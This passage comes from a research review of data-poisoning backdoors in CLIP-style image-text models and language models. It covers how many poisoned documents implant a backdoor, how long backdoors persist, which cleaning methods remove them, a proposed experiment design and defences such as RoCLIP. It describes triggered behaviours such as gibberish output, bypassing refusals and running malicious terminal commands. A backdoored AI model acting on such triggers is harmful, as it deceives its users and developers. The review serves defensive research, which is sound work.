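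The ablation does not report clean accuracy for each model, so we cannot calculate how much accuracy each model loses when it is cleaned to remove the backdoor. A model pretrained on 500,000 pairs is probably much less accurate than one pretrained on 3 million, and it might lose a different share of its accuracy during cleaning. Each row also describes a single model.

The trend may arise because the model sees poisoned pairs less often when the dataset is larger, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this explanation. With batches of 128 pairs, about one batch in three contains a poisoned pair when the dataset has 500,000 pairs, compared with one in 16 when it has 3 million. The larger dataset gives the model more clean updates between poisoned pairs, and these may weaken the link between the trigger and "banana". A difference in the strength of that link would hardly show up in ASR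 before cleaning, which was already close to 100%.

Supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 0.24% or less in every case, so the amount of pretraining data or poison did not matter for a developer who had labelled images and was willing to give up zero-shot classification.

### Three million pairs against six million

Verma and colleagues kept the poison rate at 0.05% when they moved from CC3M to CC6M, so the number of poisoned examples doubled from 1,500 to 3,000. The removal cost stayed near zero for models trained with only the contrastive objective, but rose from 16.9% to 45.3% for models trained with the combined objective.

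The extra data, the extra poison or both could have caused that rise. Write C(n, k) for the removal cost of a combined-objective model pretrained on n pairs with k of them poisoned. The increase splits into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}C(6\text{M},3000)-C(3\text{M},1500)={}&\big[C(6\text{M},1500)-C(3\text{M},1500)\big]\\&+\big[C(6\text{M},3000)-C(6\text{M},1500)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding clean data without changing the number of poisoned pairs, and the second is the effect of doubling that number. The experiment gives only their sum, 28.4 percentage points, because it does not include a model with 6 million pairs and 1,500 poisoned ones. If such a model had a removal cost of 40%, the extra data would account for about 23 points and the extra poison for 5. If its removal cost were 10%, the extra data would have lowered the cost by about 7 points and the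 extra poison would have raised it by 35. The results of Bansal and colleagues make the second case plausible, although they cleaned only models trained with the contrastive objective alone.

The comparison suggests that the poison rate alone does not determine how difficult a backdoor is to remove. The rate stayed the same, but the difficulty nearly tripled for the combined objective. This difference could be chance variation, since it comes from only two models.

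The CC3M and CC6M models differed in more than the size of their datasets. CC6M comes from a different collection, so it is not CC3M with more pairs added. The CC6M model was also more accurate before cleaning and had received twice as many weight updates.

However, both models were cleaned for the same 20 passes. Cleaning the CC6M model for 100 passes brought its drop in accuracy to within about seven points of the CC3M model's drop after 20. Longer cleaning might have reduced the CC3M model's drop too. Still, much of the increase from 17% to 45% may have occurred because the model with more pretraining needed longer cleaning, not because it had to lose more accuracy.

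The stable result for the contrastive-only models also doesn't rule out that one backdoor was somewhat more persistent than the other, because CleanCLIP was strong enough to remove both.

### How many poisoned documents implant a backdoor in a language model?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested dataset size at a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, but they mostly studied how it affects implanting a backdoor. They pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard run for each model size used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a given amount of computation.

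The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random into the training data.

An attack counted as successful if the perplexity of the model's text was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

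The table shows how thinly 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, are spread as the dataset grows. The last column is the size of the training set divided by 250.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Average distance between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
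| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

The poison rate fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack remained about as effective. The backdoors also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents during training, especially in the runs that used 500 of them.

Model size and dataset size rise together in the table, so two opposing effects could cancel out. More clean text might dilute the poison, while a larger model might learn the backdoor from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of text, so the full set of runs spans 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran each of their 24 configurations with three random seeds. At a fixed poison count, the fourfold change in dataset size made little difference to how effectively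 the attack implanted the backdoor in these two models. This test isolates the effect of dataset size better than any of the CLIP comparisons.

They found a similar result with another backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from three points: about a quarter of the way through, halfway and almost at the end. At a fixed learning rate, four batches of poisoned data were enough for a high attack success rate at all three points, despite the different amounts of clean text the model had already seen.

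Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the results, with n as the dataset size and k as the poison count:

$$\text{ASR}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

According to the formula, reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number needed is "near-constant" in the sense that it rises by only about four when the dataset grows a hundredfold. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

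The order of the data did matter. When the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, 20 were too few to implant the backdoor, but 100 were enough. With less clean fine-tuning beforehand, fewer poisoned examples were needed. So clean data can sometimes make implantation harder, although the Pythia experiment found no such effect.

### Do these backdoors last?

Souly and colleagues ran several smaller tests of persistence, and clean training weakened the backdoor in all of them. They state that they did not assess whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, so the finding about 250 documents does not mean that such backdoors are permanent.

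| Model | When the poison entered | Clean training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Halfway through pretraining | At least 1,700 more steps of pretraining | ASR fell slowly |
| Pythia 6.9B | Near the end of pretraining | The rest of pretraining, about 1,000 steps | ASR fell slowly but the backdoor remained |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Start of fine-tuning | 100,000 examples | ASR near zero |
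| GPT-3.5-turbo | During fine-tuning | At least 100 examples of simulated alignment | ASR below 30% |
| Pythia 6.9B | During pretraining | 2,000 examples of simulated alignment | ASR near zero |

More pretraining on clean text was the weakest treatment. In the second test, the attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped quickly at first and then very slowly. In an invented example, if the first 100 steps lower ASR by 20 points, the next 20-point drop takes another 900 steps. The model had seen five entirely poisoned batches, or about 5,000 examples, so the test is weak evidence about a backdoor that comes from 250 documents.

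The first test compared three ways of mixing the poison into the training data. All three gave an ASR of almost 100%, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds. One faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. As in CLIP, backdoors with nearly equal ASR before cleaning did not persist equally. Having tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues do not say which features of the poisoning make a backdoor last.

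The simulated alignment data was much more effective, probably because it directly opposed the backdoor. It consisted of questions in German with answers in English, which trained the models not to produce German. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly reduced the ASR. For Pythia, the ASR was near zero whether or not the model first received ordinary instruction training.

This is a reasonable stand-in for safety training when the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, because developers already train models to refuse those. It is a poor one when the backdoor's behaviour is unexpected, since a developer who doesn't suspect that a model might switch to German has no reason to train against it. Souly and colleagues also did not check whether the training had erased the backdoors or only suppressed them, as happened with the image classifiers that relearned their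 triggers from a few examples.

None of these tests varies the size of the pretraining dataset and then compares how hard the backdoor is to remove. Souly and colleagues also don't report trying to remove the backdoors from the 72 models in their main experiment, although those models would have suited the question well. When the 13-billion-parameter model was trained, about a billion tokens of clean text separated one poisoned document from the next, and the backdoor still formed, so the model must have kept some trace of the earlier documents across those gaps. This indirectly suggests that ordinary pretraining text erases such traces slowly. However, the poisoning continued until the end of training, so the result does not show how long a finished backdoor would last without more poisoned documents.

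### The same poison count can have very different effects

Later work suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters less than the 250-document result implies. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the same clean data and the same number of poisoned examples, but varied which poisoned examples they chose from a pool of candidates. Across three backdoor settings, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on this choice. An attacker who selects examples carefully may therefore need fewer of them than random sampling suggests.

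The CC3M and CC6M models learned from different poisoned images, and each dataset had only one set of them. If the choice of poisoned examples affects persistence as much as it affected implantation in Llama, that choice, rather than dataset size, could account for some of the difference in how hard the backdoors were to remove.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples can make a backdoor stronger. In one test, they trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

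In the first dataset, the patch always appeared with a digit from 0 to 4, so the network could learn to predict the label "7" from the digits themselves. With the added images, only the patch could explain the label. The effect was even larger in a language model. Qwen3-8B did not learn a backdoor from 5,000 poisoned examples alone, but with 100,000 similar clean examples added, the trigger produced the attacker's behaviour 72% of the time. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

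Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples strengthened the backdoor most when they closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger, while unrelated data weakened it. A CLIP pretraining dataset already contains many ordinary pictures with correct captions, so adding more would probably help an attacker much less. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data also included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned one, which may be why more clean data made so little difference. Both studies examined how backdoors are implanted, and neither tested removal across different dataset sizes.

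### More harmful behaviours and larger models

A harmful action may take more poison to implant than a simple behaviour like producing gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested this with their backdoor in terminal agents. They lowered the poison rate for a 4-billion-parameter model while keeping the dataset at 100 billion tokens, so the poison count fell in proportion. The table shows the ASR after all the clean post-training, again allowing 32 attempts per prompt.

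| Poison rate | Approximate poisoned tokens | ASR after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% |

The lowest poisoning rate corresponds to 2,500 short documents, which together contain about as many tokens as the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. That much poison made every model in the earlier study produce gibberish, but here it produced the malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts. The gap might exist because the command is a harder behaviour to teach than gibberish, or because these models were post-trained, whereas the earlier study measured its backdoors straight after pretraining.

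Each row describes one model, and Hu and colleagues attribute the reversed order of the last two to chance. Results can vary widely between seeds. The figure in the first row is about twice the 10.5% average over three seeds with the same settings.

In the same study, ASR rose with model size, but this doesn't directly show how dataset size affects ASR because all the models trained on 100 billion tokens. The smallest model therefore had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25.

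Whether a harmful backdoor survives may depend more on whether later training opposes the behaviour it triggers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training (DPO) deactivated a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning. After DPO, the model's answers received similar reward scores with and without the trigger. The preference data favoured harmless answers, and the backdoor presumably made the model comply with harmful requests, so the training opposed it directly. Preference data from the same collection had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' malicious command, which looks like ordinary terminal work. The two backdoors also entered at different stages of training, which may partly explain the different results.

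No one seems to have published an experiment yet that poisons the pretraining data of a language model with more than 13 billion parameters. Developers now also often add a stage after pretraining in which the model trains on a larger share of high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that it is unknown how this stage affects the persistence of backdoors.

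## What experiment would settle the question?

Researchers could settle most of the question by pretraining CLIP-style models that differ only in objective, dataset size and poison count, then cleaning them all the same way. The design below uses 45 poisoned models and 27 unpoisoned ones. It would take roughly 49,000 GPU-hours, but a first stage using a tenth of that compute could show whether an added self-supervised loss makes a backdoor harder to remove.

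### Forty-five poisoned models

The experiment compares three objectives: the image-text contrastive loss alone, the combined objective, and the contrastive loss plus a captioning loss. A captioning loss trains an extra network, called a decoder, to write the caption word by word from the image. For an image $I$ with caption words $w_1,\dots,w_L$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},I).$$

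Verma and colleagues list captioning among the additions that have improved CLIP. Unlike the self-supervised loss, a captioning loss doesn't compare an image with an altered copy of itself. A captioning loss that raises accuracy should therefore make backdoors persist if higher accuracy is the cause, but not if the self-supervised loss is responsible.

The experiment would pretrain models with each objective on datasets of three sizes, using two poisoning rules. One rule poisons 1,500 pairs regardless of dataset size, and the other poisons 0.05% of the data.

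| Pretraining pairs | Fixed count | Fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1,500 (0.1%) | 750 (0.05%) |
| 3 million | 1,500 (0.05%) | 1,500 (0.05%) |
| 6 million | 1,500 (0.025%) | 3,000 (0.05%) |

With three random seeds, the experiment needs 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 models. The two rules give the same count at 3 million pairs, so there are five combinations of size and count instead of six.

The seed should determine the initial weights, the order of the data and which images carry the trigger. The experiment should use the same three seeds for all three objectives, so that the poisoned images are the same for each objective.

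The datasets should be nested: researchers would draw 6 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, choose 3 million of those at random, then 1.5 million of those. CC3M is no longer a good source, because Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of its pairs. Some of its dead links now return a picture reading "this image is no longer available", which gets paired with the original caption. Researchers should remove such pictures and save a fixed copy of the rest.

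The training data should also exclude the source of an unintentional backdoor, which Huang and colleagues traced to 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake in CC3M, all with the same caption. They reconstructed triggers from models trained on CC3M and Conceptual 12M, with attack success rates (ASR) of 92.38% and 98.92%, respectively. If those pictures were left in, a supposedly unpoisoned model would be trained on about half as many accidental poisoned examples as this experiment plants on purpose.

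The experiment should use a ResNet-50 image encoder and a noisy patch as the trigger, because that combination reliably implants a backdoor. In Huang and colleagues' tests on CC3M, the label-consistent attack had a success rate of 95.0% on a ResNet-50 but 19.0% on a ViT. For WaNet, the rates were 83.8% and 12.2%.

### Making the objective the only difference

All models should be trained with the same batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of updates. A batch size of 1,024 would match the training runs used for the cost estimate below.

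Equal computation is harder to arrange because the self-supervised loss processes an altered copy of every image and caption, which roughly doubles the work per update. A good solution is to give every model the altered copies and apply the image-text loss to both versions of each pair. The combined objective then differs only in the loss that compares the two versions. Giving every model the copies also rules them out as the reason the backdoor persists. This is better than giving the contrastive-only model twice as many updates, because that model would then see each poisoned pair twice as often.

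Singh and colleagues point out that flipping an image to make an altered copy can make its caption false, for instance if the caption gives the relative position of two objects. The comparison would stay fair because all the models would train on the same false captions, but the captioning decoder would still add some computation.

Every model makes 30 passes over its data, so each poisoned pair appears equally often at every size, but the 6-million-pair models receive twice as many updates as the 3-million-pair ones. Training three extra contrastive-only models and three extra combined models for 60 passes on 3 million pairs would show whether the additional updates matter.

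Researchers should clean the final checkpoint of every model, since that is what a developer would use. At 3 million pairs, they should also clean checkpoints with matched accuracy. They should train each intermediate checkpoint briefly while lowering the learning rate to zero, so that its weights settle.

The most important control is an unpoisoned counterpart for each objective, size and seed, which adds 27 models. Let $s$ stand for the cleaning settings (the method, learning rate and number of passes). Write $L_p(s)$ for the share of its accuracy that a poisoned model loses under those settings, and $L_u(s)$ for the share its unpoisoned counterpart loses. If $s^*$ is the setting that gives the lowest removal cost, then

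$$\text{removal cost}=L_p(s^*)=L_u(s^*)+\big[L_p(s^*)-L_u(s^*)\big].$$

The term outside the brackets is the loss from the fine-tuning itself, and the bracketed term is the extra loss in a model with a backdoor. To take invented figures, if a combined-objective model loses 45% when its backdoor is removed and its unpoisoned counterpart loses 38%, the bracketed term is only seven points.

This would not prove that the backdoor was easy to remove, because a persistent backdoor may require settings that would damage any model. Researchers also need to compare unpoisoned models across objectives at the same settings. If an unpoisoned contrastive-only model also loses 38% at $s^*$, the two objectives produce equally fragile models, and removing the combined-objective backdoor does more damage because it takes harsher fine-tuning.

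### Cleaning and measurement

The experiment should include CleanCLIP, Perturb and Recover, and InverTune. For the first two, every model gets the same 12 learning rates, starting at 0.000001 and doubling each time to about 0.002. Each run lasts 20 passes over 100,000 clean pairs. Each of the three best learning rates then gets a new run of 100 passes, because longer cleaning helped considerably in the original study. InverTune needs much less training, but it should also get 12 trials per model.

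Picking the best of several hundred saved versions makes a method look better than it is. To limit this, researchers can choose the settings on half of ImageNet's test images and report results on the other half.

Researchers should also report the result that a developer who doesn't know the trigger would get. Such a developer could, for example, take the last model from each 20-pass run, discard any that have lost more than 10% of their original clean accuracy, and keep the one trained with the highest learning rate. Researchers would measure ASR only after making this choice.

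The 5% ASR threshold is arbitrary, so the results should include the full curve of accuracy against ASR. For any limit $r$, the curve gives

$$A(r)=\max\{\text{clean accuracy of saved versions with ASR}\le r\}.$$

A procedure that never gets below 5% should be given a removal cost of 100%, because leaving it out of the average would hide the worst failures.

Finally, a short retraining test would check whether the backdoor returns. Researchers would briefly train each cleaned model on 10,000 new pairs, five of them with the trigger, and do the same to its counterpart that had been cleaned but never poisoned. If ASR rises much faster in the model that once had the backdoor, cleaning left part of it in place.

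### What each explanation predicts

In this table, "gap" means the difference in removal cost between combined-objective and contrastive-only models.

| Explanation | Predicted result | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The self-supervised loss implants the backdoor more firmly | A gap with every cleaning method, although unpoisoned models are equally fragile | No gap with methods other than CleanCLIP, or an equally large gap between unpoisoned models |
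| CleanCLIP fails because it repeats a pretraining loss | A gap with CleanCLIP only | An equally large gap with the other methods |
| Combined-objective models are fragile | Unpoisoned combined-objective models also lose more accuracy at the same settings | Unpoisoned models lose the same share under both objectives |
| Higher accuracy makes backdoors persist | More accurate captioning models are also hard to clean, and the gap disappears at matched accuracy | Captioning models are more accurate but easy to clean, or the gap remains at matched accuracy |
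| Batch size or altered copies caused the original gap | No gap once all models share them | The gap remains |
| Persistence depends only on the poison rate | Removal cost stays constant across sizes at 0.05% | It changes with size at 0.05% |
| Persistence depends only on the poison count | Removal cost stays constant across sizes at 1,500 poisoned pairs | It changes with size at 1,500 pairs |

Several explanations could be partly true. For instance, the self-supervised loss might make the backdoor more persistent and also make the model more fragile. The size of each effect therefore matters more than a yes-or-no answer.

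If there were no gap under Perturb and Recover, the method might be strong enough to remove both backdoors even if one is more persistent. Comparing how many steps it takes to remove each one would help detect this. The captioning models can test the accuracy explanation only if the captioning loss raises accuracy at this scale.

### Does the effect of the objective depend on dataset size?

Let $C_o(n,k)$ be the average removal cost over three seeds for objective $o$, with $n$ pretraining pairs and $k$ poisoned ones. The interaction between objective and size is

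$$\begin{aligned}D={}&\big[C_{\text{combined}}(6\text{M},1500)-C_{\text{combined}}(1.5\text{M},1500)\big]\\&-\big[C_{\text{contrastive}}(6\text{M},1500)-C_{\text{contrastive}}(1.5\text{M},1500)\big].\end{aligned}$$

Suppose quadrupling the data lowers the removal cost from 40% to 28% for the combined objective and from 3% to 1% for the contrastive loss (invented figures). Then D is −12 − (−2) = −10, so the gap between the objectives shrinks by ten percentage points. The same calculation with 3,000 and 1,500 poisoned pairs, with the dataset size fixed at 6 million, gives the interaction between objective and poison count.

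The precision of D depends on how much results vary between seeds. If the standard deviation is σ, each average has a standard error of σ/√3, and D, which combines four averages, has a standard error of about 1.15σ. If σ is five points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either side of the estimate. In Verma and colleagues' main experiment, the gap grew by about 26 points between CC3M and CC6M. Three seeds would probably be enough to detect an effect that large, but could be too few to detect one of five or ten points.

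If removal costs are again near zero for all the contrastive-only models, an effect of dataset size could still show up in the number of cleaning steps needed to bring the attack success rate down to 5% at a fixed learning rate.

### Cost, code and open models

Huang and colleagues report about 100 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU for each poisoned CC3M model. Each run made 30 passes over 2.3 million pairs, or 69 million pairs in total, which works out at 1.45 GPU-hours per million. Their Conceptual 12M runs took about 400 hours each, so the cost seems to grow roughly in line with dataset size. Processing altered copies would double it to about 2.9 hours per million pairs. With nine combinations of objective and seed, the poisoned models would therefore need

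$$9\times30\times(1.5+1.5+3+6+6)\times2.9\approx14{,}100\ \text{GPU-hours}.$$

| Part of the experiment | Models | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with poison | 45 | 14,100 |
| Pretraining without poison | 27 | 8,200 |
| CleanCLIP and Perturb and Recover | 72 | 22,500 |
| Cleaning the matched checkpoints | 12 | 3,800 |
| Total | | 48,600 |

Cleaning would take more compute than pretraining, because each model needs so many cleaning runs. The cleaning estimates assume the same compute per pair as pretraining. The total would be about a month on 64 A100s, roughly seven times the 6,700 GPU-hours that Huang and colleagues estimate for reproducing their whole paper. This total leaves out the captioning decoder, the six extra models, InverTune and the evaluations.

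A smaller experiment makes sense first. Researchers could train contrastive-only and combined-objective models on 3 million pairs, with and without poison, using three seeds for each. They would then clean these 12 models for 20 passes with CleanCLIP and with Perturb and Recover. This would take about 4,800 GPU-hours, or 25 days on the eight A100s that Verma and colleagues used for pretraining. It would test the explanations based on firm implantation, a repeated loss, fragility and batch size. It would also estimate σ, which would show whether three seeds are enough for the full experiment.

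Much of the software already exists. Verma and colleagues have published their code, and Singh and colleagues have released their code and models. According to Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, a catalogue entry for Huang and colleagues' code, the pretraining script records which images it poisoned, where it placed the trigger and which false caption it used. That record would make it easy to use the same poisoned data with each objective.

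Huang and colleagues also offer a collection of backdoored CLIP models on Hugging Face. According to its page, one of them learned a label-consistent "banana" backdoor from CC3M at a poison rate of 0.1%. Researchers could use these models to test their cleaning code before they pay for any pretraining. The models can't replace the new ones, because their training data and settings differ from those in the design.

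Poisoning models that others have already pretrained, as Singh and colleagues did, would take less computation. It could test how the objective affects a backdoor that forms during later training, but not how the original pretraining objective or dataset size does.

Existing benchmarks would help less. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tests five kinds of malicious behaviour, including refusing requests and substituting one concept for another, in models that generate text about images. In one set of results, a text trigger had an ASR of at least 98% for four of these behaviours and 73% for concept substitution. But the benchmark plants its backdoors during fine-tuning and keeps the image encoder frozen, so it can't compare encoders by their pretraining objective. A later study might still adapt its tasks to test whether a backdoor left in a cleaned image encoder affects the text that a larger system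 writes.

### A counterpart for language models

The same design could work for language models. The experiment would compare next-token prediction alone, next-token prediction with an added loss for predicting several tokens ahead, and masked diffusion. Everything else would stay the same, including the text, the poisoned documents, the number of updates and the examples used in later training.

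A suitable model size is 600 million parameters, the smallest that Souly and colleagues used, with training datasets of 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens. If the 12-billion-token dataset has 500 poisoned documents and the poisoning rate is fixed, the smallest dataset will have 250 and the largest 1,000. Starting from 250 instead would leave only 125 in the smallest dataset, which might be too few, since 100 were not enough in their experiments.

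Their gibberish backdoor is a good choice because a model can exhibit it right after pretraining. Researchers would measure ASR and performance on ordinary text at that point and again after each stage of clean training. As with CLIP, each model needs an unpoisoned counterpart.

The clearest comparison would be between the two next-token models, because researchers could drop the added loss after pretraining and fine-tune both with the same objective. A masked diffusion model would normally keep its own loss during fine-tuning, so if its backdoor lasted longer, either pretraining or fine-tuning could be the cause. The diffusion model may also need more poisoned examples, so a pilot should find a number that works for all three objectives before the main runs begin.

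Pretraining 45 poisoned language models would take about 5,200 A100 GPU-hours, less than half the GPU-hours needed to pretrain the poisoned CLIP models. This figure uses the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and assumes the GPUs run at 40% of their peak speed.

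## How should backdoor risk affect the choice of objective?

Verma and colleagues advise people who train on web data to use only the image-text contrastive loss. They concede that this "might slightly hurt the accuracy", but think it is worthwhile because it makes backdoors easier to remove. The advice suits a developer who cleans every model as a precaution and would gain little accuracy from an added self-supervised loss. The case for it is much weaker if the developer cleans only after finding a backdoor or uses a vision transformer (ViT).

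### How much accuracy does the simpler loss give up?

Verma and colleagues do not measure how much accuracy is sacrificed, because they deliberately compared models of similar accuracy. Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021) provide an estimate in *SLIP*. They trained the same ViT on unpoisoned data with CLIP's loss and with SLIP, which adds a self-supervised loss on images but not on captions. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for three pretraining datasets. The largest, YFCC15M, has 15 million images with titles or descriptions.

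| Pretraining data | Zero-shot, CLIP | Zero-shot, SLIP | SLIP's gain, zero-shot | SLIP's gain, trained classifier | SLIP's gain, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 17.1% | 23.0% | 5.9 points | 12.1 points | 1.9 points |
| CC12M | 36.5% | 40.7% | 4.2 points | 4.7 points | 1.0 point |
| YFCC15M | 37.6% | 42.8% | 5.2 points | 5.6 points | 2.1 points |

A loss of four to six points is more than slight. The loss also depends on how people use the model. It would be 12 points for someone who trains a classifier on top of a frozen CC3M encoder, but only one or two for someone who fine-tunes the whole encoder on labelled images. On YFCC15M, the zero-shot gain was between 5.2 and 5.8 points for all three ViT sizes tested.

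A developer might recover some of this accuracy in other ways. On 64 GPUs, SLIP took 30.5 hours to train and CLIP took 22.3, so a developer who uses the simpler loss has computation to spare. Mu and colleagues also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 CLIP model from 31.3% to 34.6%, mainly by changing how they augmented the training images. Further augmentation improved their ViT by at most 0.8 points. Fini and colleagues had more success with plain CLIP, matching most of the gains that earlier work had credited to new objectives. In Bansal and colleagues' small poisoned models, those trained with the combined objective were usually less accurate than those trained with the simpler one.

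The sacrifice could therefore range from zero to about six points. A developer can measure it with two small training runs, which is more reliable than using a figure from someone else's data.

### When is the trade worth making?

For a developer who always cleans the model, accuracy after cleaning is the relevant measure. In the main CC6M experiment, this was 24.04% for the contrastive-only model and 13.05% for the combined-objective model. Even if the combined-objective model had started five points higher and kept that whole gain through cleaning, it would have reached only about 18%.

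A developer who cleans only after discovering a backdoor has to weigh a certain loss against a possible one. Let $s$ be the accuracy given up by choosing the simpler loss, $d$ the extra accuracy that cleaning costs under the combined objective, and $p$ the probability that the developer ends up cleaning. The simpler loss gives the higher expected accuracy when

$$s < p\,d, \qquad\text{so the break-even probability is}\qquad p^{*}=\frac{s}{d}.$$

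In the CC6M experiment, the combined-objective model lost 10.8 points after cleaning and the other model gained 0.3, so $d$ is about 11. If the sacrifice is two points (an illustrative figure), the break-even probability is 2/11, or about 18%. The next table adds the smallest and largest sacrifices from the SLIP experiments. Its last column uses the result of cleaning for 100 passes, which reduces $d$ to about six points.

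| Accuracy given up | Break-even probability, 20 cleaning passes | Break-even probability, 100 cleaning passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (illustrative) | 18% | 33% |
| 4.2 points (SLIP on CC12M) | 38% | 70% |
| 5.9 points (SLIP on CC3M) | 54% | 98% |

These probabilities are high, especially since $p$ is the chance of discovering a backdoor rather than the chance that one exists. Suppose that 5% of comparable datasets contain a working backdoor and that the developer would discover 20% of those backdoors (both figures are invented). Then $p$ is 1%, and the simpler loss is worth giving up only about a tenth of a point of accuracy. On accuracy alone, a developer who waits for evidence of a backdoor has little reason to follow the recommendation.

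That calculation leaves out the harm from undiscovered backdoors, which can be much more important. The pretraining objective does little to prevent this harm directly, because the attack success rate (ASR) before cleaning was around 99% or higher for both objectives. But it affects whether a developer can clean a model without evidence of a backdoor and still keep its performance. On CC6M, precautionary cleaning did not reduce the contrastive-only model's performance.

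Suppose, using invented figures, that each point of accuracy is worth $100,000 to the developer, that an undiscovered backdoor would do $50 million of damage, and that the chance of having one is 1%. The expected damage is $500,000. With the combined objective, cleaning would lower accuracy by 11 points, a loss worth $1.1 million, so the developer would rationally accept the risk. With the contrastive loss, they would give up two points, worth $200,000, but cleaning would not lower accuracy further. If cleaning prevents the damage, they are $300,000 better off than if they had accepted the risk. If the chance of a backdoor were 0.2%, the expected damage would be only $100,000, less than the value of the two points given up.

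The best argument for the simpler, contrastive-only loss is that it makes routine cleaning practical. Cleaning still needs clean data, because five poisoned examples in the cleaning set left the contrastive-only models with an attack success rate of 30–50%. Verma and colleagues' claim that their advice holds even when a few poisoned examples remain is therefore too optimistic.

### Weaknesses in the recommendation

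Cleaning was most damaging with the ViT encoder, where it reduced the contrastive-only model's accuracy by 30% and the combined-objective model's by 41%. Precautionary cleaning therefore meant a large loss of accuracy with either objective. Applying those percentages to the SLIP accuracies gives a rough estimate of each model's accuracy after cleaning.

| Pretraining data | Contrastive only, after cleaning | With the self-supervised loss, after cleaning |
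|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 12.0% | 13.6% |
| CC12M | 25.6% | 24.0% |
| YFCC15M | 26.3% | 25.3% |

These estimates combine two studies with different data and training settings, and assume that a more accurate model loses the same share of its accuracy. Still, they show that the 11-point advantage from the ResNet-50 experiment may not carry over. Even a developer who always cleans the model would gain only one or two points from the simpler loss on the larger datasets, and would lose about the same amount on CC3M.

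The recommendation also depends heavily on using CleanCLIP to remove the backdoor. The newer removal methods have not been tested on combined-objective models. If one of them worked equally well on both kinds of model, there would be no reason to give up any accuracy.

The models trained from scratch were also at most 24% accurate, far below what people expect of a deployed model. The combined objective still did worse in the more accurate models poisoned from a public checkpoint, but that test did not vary the original pretraining objective.

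Finally, a developer who finds a backdoor still has the training data, so they can remove the poisoned pairs and train again instead of repairing the model. At the scale of the SLIP experiments, retraining takes about 2,000 GPU-hours, which many organisations would prefer to losing half of the model's accuracy. The option to retrain limits how much a developer can lose by choosing the combined objective. That limit is much higher for large models, and Singh and colleagues say they studied fine-tuning instead because training from scratch is expensive.

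### Defences during pretraining

A developer can also try to stop the backdoor from forming. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, propose RoCLIP, which periodically ignores the captions that came with the images. It keeps a changing pool of captions, equal in size to about 2% of the dataset. On every third pass through the data, it pairs each image with the caption in the pool whose embedding is closest:

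$$T_j^{*}=\arg\min_{T\in\text{pool}}\lVert \tilde I_j-T\rVert,$$

where $\tilde I_j$ is the embedding of an altered copy of image j. Training then uses $T_j^{*}$ in place of the image's own caption.

Early in training, the encoder still treats a triggered picture of a dog as a dog, so the closest caption in the pool is likely to describe a dog, and the false banana caption goes unused on that pass. An ordinary dog picture also gets a caption about dogs, though one less precise than its own. The other two passes use the original captions, because matching to the pool is unreliable at first and would hurt accuracy if it were done on every pass. RoCLIP also alters the images and captions on every pass.

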